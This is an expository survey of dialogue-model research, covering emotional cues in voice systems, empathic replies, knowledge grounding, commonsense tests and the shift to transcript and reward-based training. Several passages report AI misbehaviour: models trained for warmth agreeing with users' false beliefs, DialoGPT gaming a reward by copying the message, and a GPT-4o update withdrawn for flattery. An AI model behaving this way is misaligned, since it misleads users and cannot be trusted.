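Voice systems that take in audio directly can detect how a person speaks as well as what they say. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four such systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with callers whose voices contradicted their words. In one scenario, the system acted as an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call routinely in all five runs. In another, a caller with a frightened voice requested a bank transfer, and the systems approved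 it in 19 of 20 runs.

Three of the four systems could usually recognize distress, fear or sarcasm in a speaker's voice when the researchers asked about it directly, but it had little influence on what they did. Telling the systems not to rely on the words alone helped with the bank transfer, which they then escalated in 15 of 20 runs, but they kept the line open for the crying caller in only one of 20. The study used synthetic voices and only three scenarios.

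*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) found the same gap between recognizing cues and acting on them in a larger test of 28 systems and 183 scenarios. The leading systems recognized cues in the audio about as often as human volunteers did (77% and 79%, after correction for guessing). But when the audio indicated that the caller needed protection, the 28 systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time, compared with 58% for a system that received only a transcript.

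When the four leading systems had recognized acute alarm, such as panic or gasping, they still followed the caller's words in 6% of cases, compared with 52% for quieter states, such as confusion or resignation. They did much better on emotional calls when their instructions stated what to do about the caller's condition. Without such a rule, they did not do detectably better than the transcript-only system.

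Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *EmoS* (2026) tested whether speech models can judge how well a reply suits an emotion. The models graded the emotional quality of spoken replies on a four-point scale. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the correct grade 54.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for people and 26.4% for random guessing. On clips of real conversations from YouTube, its accuracy fell to 43.3%. Newer models than those tested existed by 2026.

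### Wording a fitting reply

Chat models' written replies now score higher than people's on the kind of rating that Rashkin and colleagues used, at least when readers don't know who wrote them. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Replies by people with a background in psychology averaged 3.71 for empathy, while the averages for three language models were between 4.14 and 4.20, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations.

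Comparisons with health professionals give similar results. The meta-analysis *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* covers 15 studies, 13 of which found significantly higher empathy ratings for chatbots. The average advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. These studies used only text, which leaves out a doctor's voice and manner, and the ratings came from stand-ins rather than the patients themselves.

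Gueorguieva and colleagues also examined how the replies achieved their ratings by dividing the replies into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating their feelings and giving advice. Most of the models' replies began with paraphrase and validation, sometimes with an expression of sympathy, and then gave advice or information. This pattern matched 88 to 92% of the models' replies but only 61% of the human ones. Like a generic reply, the pattern suits almost any unhappy message, although the paraphrase makes the wording specific.

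The models rarely asked questions. GPT-4 Turbo did so in 5.9% of its replies. None of the three models described a similar experience of its own, which would have been false. People described a similar experience of their own in 17.2% of the replies written for the study and in 68.2% of a separate sample of Reddit comments.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, found that people reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it. High ratings for a model's wording therefore don't show that people care less than the model appears to. Personalized coaching from a language model improved people's replies without making them all alike. Kumar and colleagues also note that recipients feel less heard when they believe a reply comes from AI, even if the reply is comparable. Blind ratings leave out this effect, which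 chatbot users would normally experience.

### Warmth and accuracy

A comforting reply can also be wrong. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on 1,617 conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. They instructed GPT-4o to reassure users and validate their feelings but keep all factual details the same. The instructions appear in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

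The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees. Researchers call agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs sycophancy.

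To check whether any additional training would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth was responsible. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) used a different control, training on the original replies without changing them. Training on either the unchanged or the warm replies lowered one Llama model's score on a test of common misconceptions from 0.74 to 0.65. On a mathematics test, the unchanged replies lowered its score from 0.39 to 0.25, while the warm ones raised it slightly. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

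The unchanged replies are the more neutral control, since cold replies may improve accuracy by being direct. However, Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, which may have changed the models more. Their results are also some evidence against constant warmth. They trained three models on two datasets, with either a constantly warm tone or one that depended on the task. The constantly warm version did worse in all six comparisons on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

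*FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on the related problem of acknowledging a user's feelings without endorsing a mistaken belief. The models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Instructing them to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven then failed significantly more often to acknowledge the user's feelings. About half of these new failures were severe.

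### Effects over time

Evidence that chatbots benefit people is strongest for short periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a chatbot every day for a week. Their loneliness score averaged 36.6 before a conversation and was about 7.6 points lower afterwards. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but it did in the control group too, perhaps because participants found the daily check-ins themselves supportive.

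In a longer experiment, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a chatbot, text another new student or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks (*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*). The chatbot, "Sam", was designed to be supportive and followed principles from research on relationships. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction in loneliness at about 9%.

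Chatbots built for therapy may affect users differently than companion chatbots do. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a clinical trial suggesting that one therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and this continued use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, and this accounted for most of the association.

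This was not an experiment, and the researchers measured time with other people and final well-being in the same survey. Chatbots may have displaced human company, but people who were already becoming unhappy or isolated may also have turned to chatbots more. Nearly two thirds of the original participants didn't answer the second survey, so those who did may not be typical.

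## Facts and common sense in generated replies, 2017 to 2026

Even a sympathetic reply may be useless if it contains no facts, or the wrong ones. Suppose someone writes, "Our boiler broke last night, and it's January." The French translation, "Notre chaudière est tombée en panne hier soir, et on est en janvier", adds no information. The translator has to recognize which kind of boiler this is, but doesn't need to know what happens to a house without heating. A good reply might be "Have you got an electric heater? If the pipes freeze, they could burst." To write it, a person has to know several things the message doesn't state, including that boilers heat houses, that January is cold in much of the world and that freezing water can burst a pipe. The name of a local company that repairs boilers on Sundays would help even more, but it may not appear in any conversation the model trained on.

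The encoder-decoders of 2015 learned facts only by being trained to predict replies, and Vinyals and Le's model generated a reply saying that a spider has three legs. From 2017, researchers tried to give models better access to facts.

### Copying names and times

In a booking conversation, many of the facts a reply needs have already been mentioned. If a user wants a table at 7:30, the system has to repeat exactly that time. An ordinary decoder can easily confuse 7:30 with 8:30, or one restaurant with another, because their vectors are similar. The name of a new restaurant may not be in its vocabulary.

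Eric and Manning (2017), in *A Copy-Augmented Sequence-to-Sequence Architecture Gives Good Performance on Task-Oriented Dialogue*, let the decoder copy such words. Their encoder reads the whole conversation so far, which has m tokens. At each word of the reply, the decoder has its own state s_t, the attention vector c_t and the list of m attention weights, a_t. An attention model normally scores the possible next words from the first two. The copying model uses all three:

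o_t = U [s_t ; c_t ; a_t]

U contains learned weights, and softmax turns the scores in o_t into probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary and each position in the conversation. With the 1,229 words in Eric and Manning's data and a conversation of 60 tokens, the model has 1,289 options. If it chooses position 12, it copies the word there, even if that word never appeared in the training data.

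Pairs of identical words had made Ritter and colleagues' system repeat the message it was answering. Eric and Manning avoided this by training the model to copy only words that also occur in the restaurant database. When a user asks for a cheap restaurant in the east part of town, the model writes a database query that includes "east" and "cheap". Attention works much as it does in translation for these words, because each has a clear source in the input. But the model doesn't run the query itself, and it can copy only names that have already appeared in the conversation.

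Eric and Manning trained the model on 1,618 conversations with a restaurant booking system and tested it on 1,117 others. In the table, the score for names and values, out of 100, combines the share of those in the replies that were right with the share of the right ones that the replies included.

| Model | Replies exactly right | BLEU | Names and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network choosing from a list of replies | 41.1% | not reported | not reported |
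| Encoder-decoder | 46.4% | 55.0 | 69.7 |
| With attention | 46.0% | 56.6 | 67.1 |
| With attention and copying | 47.3% | 55.4 | 71.6 |
| Same, with word types marked | 48.0% | 56.0 | 72.9 |
| Best earlier system | 50.7% | not reported | not reported |

Copying raised the score for names and values by 4.5 points but had little effect on the rest of the reply. Marking each database word in the input with its type, such as an area or a price range, helped a little more. The BLEU scores are about ten times the best ones on Twitter because replies in a booking system vary so little. Scoring against a single reference could still be misleading. When a user wanted Australian food, the reference reply was a request to confirm this. The model generated a question about which part of town the user had in mind, which was at least as useful but counted as wrong.

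### Looking up text about the subject

Outside booking systems, the facts needed for a useful reply are rarely in the conversation. *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model* (Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone who writes that they are going to a restaurant called Kusakabe that night. An ordinary encoder-decoder replied, "Have a great time!", while a person recommended a dish. Because conversations cover only a small part of what people know, the team took facts from Foursquare, a website where customers leave tips about restaurants, shops and museums.

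Their program finds the name of a place in the message, collects the tips about it and keeps the ten whose words best match the message. The encoder turns the message into a vector u. Each tip is a list of word counts, r_i, which two matrices of learned weights, A and C, turn into two vectors:

k_i = A r_i and d_i = C r_i

p_i = exp(u · k_i) / Σ_j exp(u · k_j)

û = u + Σ_i p_i d_i

The first vector determines how relevant the tip is to the message, and the second supplies the tip's content. This is attention over tips instead of words, and the model computes it only once per reply. The decoder then starts from û, which combines the message with the most relevant tips. Developers can add a new restaurant by adding its tips, without retraining the model.

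The team used 1.1 million tips and 23 million general Twitter conversations, from which the model learned how people talk. Another million conversations mentioned a place that had tips. These extra conversations might have improved the replies by themselves, so the team also trained a model with them but without the tips. BLEU was 0.55 for the model trained on general conversations, 0.80 with the extra conversations and 1.08 with the tips as well. Nearly half the gain therefore came from more relevant training data.

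The judges' ratings separate the effect of the extra conversations from that of the tips more clearly. Seven judges compared each pair of replies, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. The extra conversations alone did not make replies more informative than the baseline's (0.499), but adding the tips did, slightly (0.521, p = 0.003). Replies with tips were about as appropriate to the conversation as the baseline's. Another version, trained to reproduce the tips themselves, gave replies that were just as informative, but judges found them clearly less appropriate (0.463).

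Some sample replies made good use of the tips. For someone looking forward to a pizzeria, a model generated a suggestion of a thin-crust pizza with bacon and pepperoni. Other replies combined tips by customers who disagreed, as in "The food is great and the service is lackluster." But when a user wished that a burger restaurant had more vegetarian options, the reply included praise for "the best j.crew in the world", a clothing shop, and a recommendation for the lemonade. Replies could also reproduce the point of view of the tips' writers. In one, a restaurant was described as a personal favourite in New York, although the model had never eaten there.

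### Everyday facts from ConceptNet

Reviews seldom include facts that everyone already knows, such as that a boiler heats a house. ConceptNet, a large public database, stores many such facts as triples of two concepts and the relation between them, such as (brittle, RelatedTo, breakable). Hao Zhou and Minlie Huang, who had worked on the *Emotional Chatting Machine*, used ConceptNet in their next model, described in *Commonsense Knowledge Aware Conversation Generation with Graph Attention* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2018). The model used 120,850 of ConceptNet's triples, covering 21,471 concepts and 44 relations.

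One test message for Zhou's model was "Why are you so breakable?" "Breakable" was not in the model's vocabulary, so an ordinary encoder would receive only a marker for an unknown word. Zhou's model first looks up every word of the message in ConceptNet. The triples it finds for "breakable" link the word to "glass", "brittle" and "rule", and together they form a small graph. A word with no triples gets a placeholder.

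The model then summarizes each graph as a vector, using static graph attention. If h_n, r_n and t_n are the vectors for the first concept, the relation and the second concept in triple n, the calculation is:

β_n = (W_r r_n)ᵀ tanh(W_h h_n + W_t t_n)

α_n = exp(β_n) / Σ_k exp(β_k)

g = Σ_n α_n [h_n ; t_n]

The attention is static because its weights depend only on the triples, not on the rest of the message. The encoder receives g along with the word's vector. Although the encoder has not learned "breakable", it now has information about glass and brittleness.

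The decoder uses dynamic graph attention, which it recomputes for each word of the reply. It first weights the graphs, then the triples within each graph. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets the probability of taking the next word from a triple instead of the ordinary vocabulary, much as the earlier model had chosen between emotional and ordinary words. For example, if γ is 0.5, the graph for "breakable" has a weight of 0.8, and the triple with "brittle" has a weight of 0.6 within that graph, then the probability of "brittle" as the next word is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. The model's reply was "Because I'm a brittle man." An ordinary encoder-decoder's reply contained two unknown-word markers.

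The team trained the models on about 3.4 million exchanges from Reddit. For comparison, they included a simpler model that could copy words from individual triples but didn't treat them as a graph. Judges compared replies to 400 messages, and the percentages leave out ties:

| Opponent | Opponent's perplexity | Judged the graph model more appropriate | Judged the graph model more informative |
|---|---|---|---|
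| Encoder-decoder | 47.02 | 61.6% | 66.2% |
| Copying from triples | 40.27 | 60.0% | 64.0% |

The graph model's perplexity was 39.18. Copying words from triples accounted for most of the improvement over the ordinary encoder-decoder, but judges preferred the graph model to the copying model. The graph model's lead over the ordinary encoder-decoder was largest for messages with words outside the vocabulary, where judges found it more informative 71.6% of the time.

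The data favoured the models that used ConceptNet, because Zhou's team had removed every exchange in which no triple linked a word in the message to a word in the reply. Looking up words in ConceptNet would help less in ordinary conversation, where many good replies have no such link.

A reply can also draw on related words and still not make sense. In Huang's slides, *Building Intelligent Chatting Machines*, a user writes that a man proposed on March 5th and that they will marry on October 10th. ConceptNet linked "married" to "engaged" and "March" to "months", and the model replied, "I'm pretty sure he's going to be engaged in the next 6 months." The couple were already engaged, but the triple did not record that an engagement begins with a proposal. Ritter and colleagues' phrase table had the same weakness. In another example, the database listed "dead" as a property of "doug", presumably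 because a contributor had a particular Doug in mind.

For the message about the boiler, the model would look up "boiler" and "January". The useful fact, that pipes burst when they freeze, is more likely to be stored under "pipe", which the message doesn't mention. *Conversation Generation with Concept Flow* follows ConceptNet's relations from one concept to the next to try to reach such facts, and reports better results on Reddit than earlier commonsense models. But following more links also brings in more irrelevant facts.

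### Learning facts from general text

Language models trained on very large amounts of general text made most of these lookups unnecessary. To predict the next word after "The boiler broke, and by morning the house was", a model has to give "freezing" a higher probability than "delicious". It learns this without labels, just as it learns grammar, because doing so reduces its prediction error. News reports, repair manuals and novels contain far more of this knowledge than Twitter conversations do, and they state it in whole sentences, which can convey details that the label "RelatedTo" omits, such as that the proposal comes before the engagement.

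The model can also use a fact without first finding a matching word, because every part of the input can influence the prediction. "Boiler", "broke" and "January" can together make the model likely to mention frozen pipes. The pretrained dialogue models that followed could draw on this knowledge without a separate fact encoder. But the facts are spread over the model's weights, so developers can't easily check, correct or update a single one. Chat systems therefore still retrieve text for opening hours, prices and recent news and add it to the model's input, as Ghazvininejad's team did with restaurant tips.

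Later test results also suggest that general text can replace a hand-built graph. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that leading models have come close to human scores on most of the older commonsense tests, one of which has questions based on ConceptNet.

### Everyday reasoning in 2026

Newer tests use questions that invite a plausible but wrong answer. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. Nine volunteers without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, and the best model in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 76.4%. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, according to a summary by Tabbit. The test's website has since struck out its claim that people outperform every model. The volunteers answered only 25 questions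 each, so a lead of about three points is too small to show that the models are better, but people no longer have a clear advantage.

Tang's BrainBench helps explain the earlier mistakes. One of its 100 questions asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The models could presumably state that a returned car has to be at the agency. But walking is usually the right advice for such a short distance, and Tang argues that this common pattern kept them from applying that fact. GPT-4o answered 39.7% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.4 70.7% and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, 80.3%. These models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. Tang doesn't report a human score. The paper also describes ten attempts at each question, which would give 1,000 answers per model, but reports only 300.

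The same model may also answer an easy question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. If it is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a 90% chance of being right ten times in a row. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, tests this by repeating simple questions and varying them slightly (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*). The best model scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

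A high score on a commonsense test does not guarantee good judgement in conversation. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) gave 23 models four widely used commonsense tests and eight tasks that depend on unstated knowledge. They checked whether the test scores predicted success at the tasks better than a model's size and general ability did. The scores were most useful for predicting whether a model could track a person's false belief or spot a physically impossible story, and of little use for predicting whether it could interpret sarcasm. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, none was among the strongest of 2026, and some tasks had fewer than 100 examples.

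### What the listener already knows

A model's training may cover the fact that frozen pipes can burst, but not whether a particular user needs to hear it. A heating engineer with a broken boiler doesn't need to be told, and a tenant may mainly want to know what the landlord has to do. Translation systems seldom have this problem, because the source's author has already decided what the listener needs to be told.

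Linguists call the knowledge that speakers share, and know they share, common ground. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) describe how people build it through acknowledgements, questions and corrections. In classic experiments, pairs of people who kept discussing the same unfamiliar shapes needed fewer and fewer words, because they had agreed on names for the shapes. Chat models can also settle on names with a user, but Poelitz and colleagues caution that a model could do this just by repeating earlier words, without any shared understanding.

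Models have often assumed common ground instead of establishing it. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were 77.5% less likely than people to take steps such as asking for clarification. The paper itself examines questions that rest on a false assumption. If a user asks why the government banned boilers last year, and there was no ban, a model that offers reasons has accepted the ban as common ground. The model may fail to correct the user even when it has the correct information.

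Newer models do ask questions, but sometimes too many or too few. *LHAW* (2026) tested models on long tasks with missing details that a simulated user could supply. Among trials in which a model asked something, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38%, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all models, asking too little was more common in failed tasks (48%) than overall (26%).

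Models that ask more clarifying questions do not necessarily converse more like people. In the building task examined in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people rarely asked what an ambiguous phrase such as "the previous one" referred to. They usually went ahead and sorted out any confusion later, whereas language models sometimes asked immediately. A wrong guess does little harm if people can drop it, but the models that Laban and colleagues tested tended to build on theirs. Poelitz and colleagues also cite research in which people were less likely to clear up a misunderstanding when they thought their partner was an AI, so users may do less to correct a model than they would a person.

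Clarifying questions can also make users less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement:

| | No questions | Two questions first |
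|---|---|---|
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the additional acceptance was reasonable, since the recommendations in the second group followed the preferences people had just given. But these preferences were unrelated to the faults. For the lock, the assistant might ask a question, learn that the user wanted professional installation, and respect that preference but miss the user's one-week deadline. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part that the questions had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

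## From message-reply pairs to whole transcripts, 2019 to 2026

The chat models that ask these clarifying questions learned from whole transcripts, whereas most dialogue models of 2015 and 2016 learned from separate pairs of inputs and replies. Researchers have since begun to train models to predict every turn of a conversation. They have also replaced the encoder and decoder with a decoder-only language model, a single network that continues one running text. They often made both changes at once, but a model can have either without the other.

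### An early case against pairs

Mei, Bansal and Walter (2016), in *Coherent Dialogue with Attention-based Language Models*, argued that an encoder-decoder learns only how people produce the latest reply, while a language model trained on the entire dialogue also learns how a conversation develops. They thought encoder-decoders suited tasks that put the same information into another form, such as translating a sentence or describing a picture. Sordoni's and Serban's teams had already trained language models on joined turns, but Mei and colleagues argued for preferring such models. *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents* (2018) still described this approach as a separate effort in a field where sequence-to-sequence models had achieved most of the success.

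Their model is a plain recurrent network with attention over everything that comes before the next word. It computes the weights α with the additive score of Bahdanau and colleagues. For word t, the attention vector is:

z_t = Σ_i α_ti r_i, for every position i before t

Here r_i joins the vector of the word at position i to the hidden state at that position. The sum covers all the earlier turns and the part of the reply the model has already written, rather than a fixed source sentence. If the conversation so far has 50 words, the first word of the reply can draw on 50 positions and the tenth on 59.

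Mei and colleagues used the three-turn film exchanges from Serban's experiments and Ubuntu support chats of 6 to 20 turns. They first compared an encoder-decoder with a language model, both without attention. The language model had lower perplexity, at 27.81 versus 35.10 on film scripts and 56.16 versus 104.61 on Ubuntu. Some of this advantage may come from more training, because the language model learned to predict the words of every turn. They found that the language model was also better when both models had attention, but gave no figures.

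Attention then improved the language model further. On the last turn of the film exchanges, Mei and colleagues report a perplexity of 23.46, against 26.31 for Serban's best hierarchical model. The lead was smaller over all three turns (25.52 against 26.81), so attention helped most where there was more conversation to draw on. On Ubuntu, attention lowered perplexity from 56.16 to 45.38, while an LSTM without attention reached only 54.93. The plain language model picked the real reply from ten candidates 11% of the time, barely better than chance, and adding attention raised this to 17%.

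In a small test, people judged the attention model's reply more coherent in 46 of 100 film exchanges and the plain language model's in 6, with no clear difference in the rest. On Ubuntu the result was 21 to 5. When a user had choppy streaming video, the attention model wrote "what video card do you have ?" and the plain model wrote "what are you trying to do ?" Neither model was an encoder-decoder, so the test supports attention over the whole conversation but doesn't show that people preferred language models to pair models.

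### Four large chatbots

In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on far more conversation, taken from Reddit. Their team at Microsoft, which included Dolan from the 2011 Twitter project, used the decoder-only transformer design of OpenAI's GPT-2. Each Reddit comment answers a post or an earlier comment, so a discussion branches like a tree. The team treated each path from the opening post to a final comment as one conversation and joined its turns into a single text. This gave them 147 million conversations from 2005 to 2017. The largest of their three models had 762 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

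To reduce generic replies, Zhang, Sun and colleagues removed from the training data replies that consisted almost entirely of very common three-word sequences. They also tested the mutual-information reranking of Li and colleagues, using it to choose among 16 replies sampled at random from the model. Reranking lowered the model's BLEU score from 4.56 to 3.94, but the judges may have preferred the reranked replies to those of real Reddit users. The researchers suggest that many of the real replies were erratic or referred to internet jokes that the judges didn't know.

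The judges strongly preferred DialoGPT to PersonalityChat, an encoder-decoder that Microsoft already offered to customers. This result doesn't show which architecture is better, because PersonalityChat was also an older model and was trained on Twitter.

Encoder-decoders led the field in 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's Meena, an encoder-decoder with 2.6 billion parameters. Luong had worked on attention for translation, and Le, also on the team, had built the subtitle model with Vinyals. Judges decided whether each of Meena's replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the team averaged the two percentages. "I don't know" can make sense as a reply but usually isn't specific. The full version of Meena scored 79%, people 86%, and the best of the other chatbots about 56%.

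Meena was still trained to predict the next token, which Vinyals and Le had called the wrong objective. Yet judges gave better ratings to the versions of Meena with lower perplexity. The version with the lowest perplexity scored 72% without filtering or adjustments to its word selection.

Facebook's BlenderBot, which Roller, Dinan and colleagues presented in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), was also an encoder-decoder. Facebook trained it on Reddit, then on smaller datasets that included PersonaChat and EmpatheticDialogues. Its developers set a minimum reply length because beam search otherwise favoured short, dull replies. When evaluators read conversations with both systems, 75% said they would rather have a long conversation with BlenderBot than with Meena. Google returned to a decoder-only design for LaMDA, which Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues described in *LaMDA*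 (2022).

| System | Design | Parameters, largest version | Training text | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, 2019 | Decoder-only | 762 million | Reddit | Strong preference over PersonalityChat |
| Meena, 2020 | Encoder-decoder | 2.6 billion | Social media conversations | 79% for sense and specificity (people: 86%) |
| BlenderBot, 2020 | Encoder-decoder | 9.4 billion | Reddit, then smaller collections | 75% preferred it to Meena |
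| LaMDA, 2022 | Decoder-only | 137 billion | Conversations and web text | About 92% of replies made sense, 79% were specific |

The scores in the last column don't give a ranking of the four systems, because the judges answered different questions about different conversations. The systems also differed in size, data and design all at once. Two of the strongest chatbots of 2020 kept the encoder-decoder architecture that researchers had invented for translation, although both put most of their layers in the decoder. Meena, for example, had one encoder block and 13 decoder blocks. Failure at conversation therefore doesn't explain why researchers later moved from encoder-decoders to decoder-only models.

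### What each training loss counts

The translation framing concerns what a model learns to predict, and this doesn't depend on whether the network has a separate encoder. Suppose that a conversation has N tokens, of which the first m are the context, including the latest message, and the rest are the reply. The two training losses are then:

L_reply = −Σ log p(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1}), for n from m + 1 to N

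L_transcript = −Σ log p(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1}), for n from 1 to N

The first is the loss that Sutskever and colleagues used for translation, with the context in place of the source sentence. The second also counts the tokens of the context. For a very short conversation, the calculation might look like this:

| Next token | Probability | Loss | Counts in L_reply | Counts in L_transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
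| Marker that opens the user's turn | – | – | No | No |
| i | 0.1 | 2.30 | No | Yes |
| miss | 0.02 | 3.91 | No | Yes |
| you | 0.5 | 0.69 | No | Yes |
| Marker that opens the model's turn | – | – | No | No |
| me | 0.4 | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
| too | 0.9 | 0.11 | Yes | Yes |
| Marker that ends the turn | 0.8 | 0.22 | Yes | Yes |

The software inserts the two opening markers, so neither loss counts them here. The transcript loss is about 8.15, of which 6.91 comes from predicting what the user wrote. The reply loss is about 1.25, the negative logarithm of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8. Reducing the reply loss raises p(reply | context), just as in an encoder-decoder. Developers often count only the reply tokens when they turn a general language model into a chat model. During that stage, a decoder-only model learns the same task as an encoder-decoder, producing a reply from a message, and differs only in its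 network.

An encoder can read the message in both directions, so its vector for "i" can reflect the later word "miss", whereas each position in a decoder-only model can use only the positions before it. A decoder-only model uses the same weights to read the message and to write the reply, so it can use what it learned from predicting web pages or books for both. The role markers show who wrote each turn, information that was missing from the subtitle data and from the words that Shin and colleagues copied from earlier turns.

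Training on several turns also becomes cheaper. Zhang, Sun and colleagues point out that the probability of all the turns after the first is a product of one factor per reply:

p(T_K, …, T₂ | T₁) = p(T₂ | T₁) × p(T₃ | T₁, T₂) × … × p(T_K | T₁, …, T_{K−1})

One pass over a ten-turn conversation therefore trains the model on nine replies, each with its full context. An encoder-decoder with a bidirectional encoder would normally need nine separate examples to cover the same replies. Its encoder would process 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 turns and its decoder nine, for a total of 54 turns instead of ten.

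The same property saves computation when the model is in use. Because new turns don't change the vectors for earlier tokens, the system can store those vectors and compute only the new ones. In long conversations, loading the stored vectors can become slow, according to *SwiftCache* (2026). If someone edits an early message, the system has to recompute everything after it, as *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) notes for its own design.

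### Training on rewards

Neither loss answers Vinyals and Le's objection that people converse to achieve something over many turns. Reinforcement learning offers a way to train for such a goal. The model writes a reply, a program gives it a reward R, and training changes the weights in proportion to:

(R − b) × ∇ log p(reply | context)

The baseline b is typically the average reward, and ∇ log p is the direction of weight change that makes the reply more probable. Replies with above-average rewards therefore become more probable, and the others less. If the reply came from a person and R − b were always 1, the update would be the same as in ordinary training. Reinforcement learning also avoids the mismatch between training and use that teacher forcing creates, because the model trains on its own replies.

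In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Li and colleagues had two copies of an encoder-decoder talk to each other. They rewarded replies that were unlikely to lead to a dull answer, that differed from the speaker's previous turn, and that fit the conversation by a mutual-information measure. Judges compared this model with one that used only the mutual-information method. They were almost evenly split on single replies, preferring the new model by 40% to 36%, but on whole conversations they preferred it by 72% to 12%. The rewards had therefore improved the later course of the conversation, which ordinary training on single replies ignores.

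However, a model can raise such a reward without conversing better. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried rewarding DialoGPT for replies from which a second network could predict the message. The reward rose steadily, but the model often ended up repeating the message, as Ritter and colleagues' system had, because a message is easiest to predict from a copy of itself. The same measure worked well for reranking 16 finished candidate replies, probably because few of them were copies.

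Ouyang, Wu and colleagues replaced hand-designed rewards with human judgements in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People ranked several answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score r that reproduced the rankings. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is modelled as:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

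If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 0.73. Reinforcement learning then raises the scores of the language model's answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

r(x, y) − β log [p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)]

Here x is the request and y is the answer. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

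The weight β determines how much variety the model keeps. The training objective is highest when p_new(y | x) is proportional to p_old(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and were equally probable at first. With β = 1, the model should end up giving A 73% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. With β = 0.1, A becomes about 22,000 times as probable as B, so the model would almost never give B, even though 27% of people prefer it. This is one way preference training could produce the sameness that Jiang and colleagues found in chat models.

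The reward model also learns any bias in the judgements. If people tend to favour long answers, or answers that agree with them, training will encourage both. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

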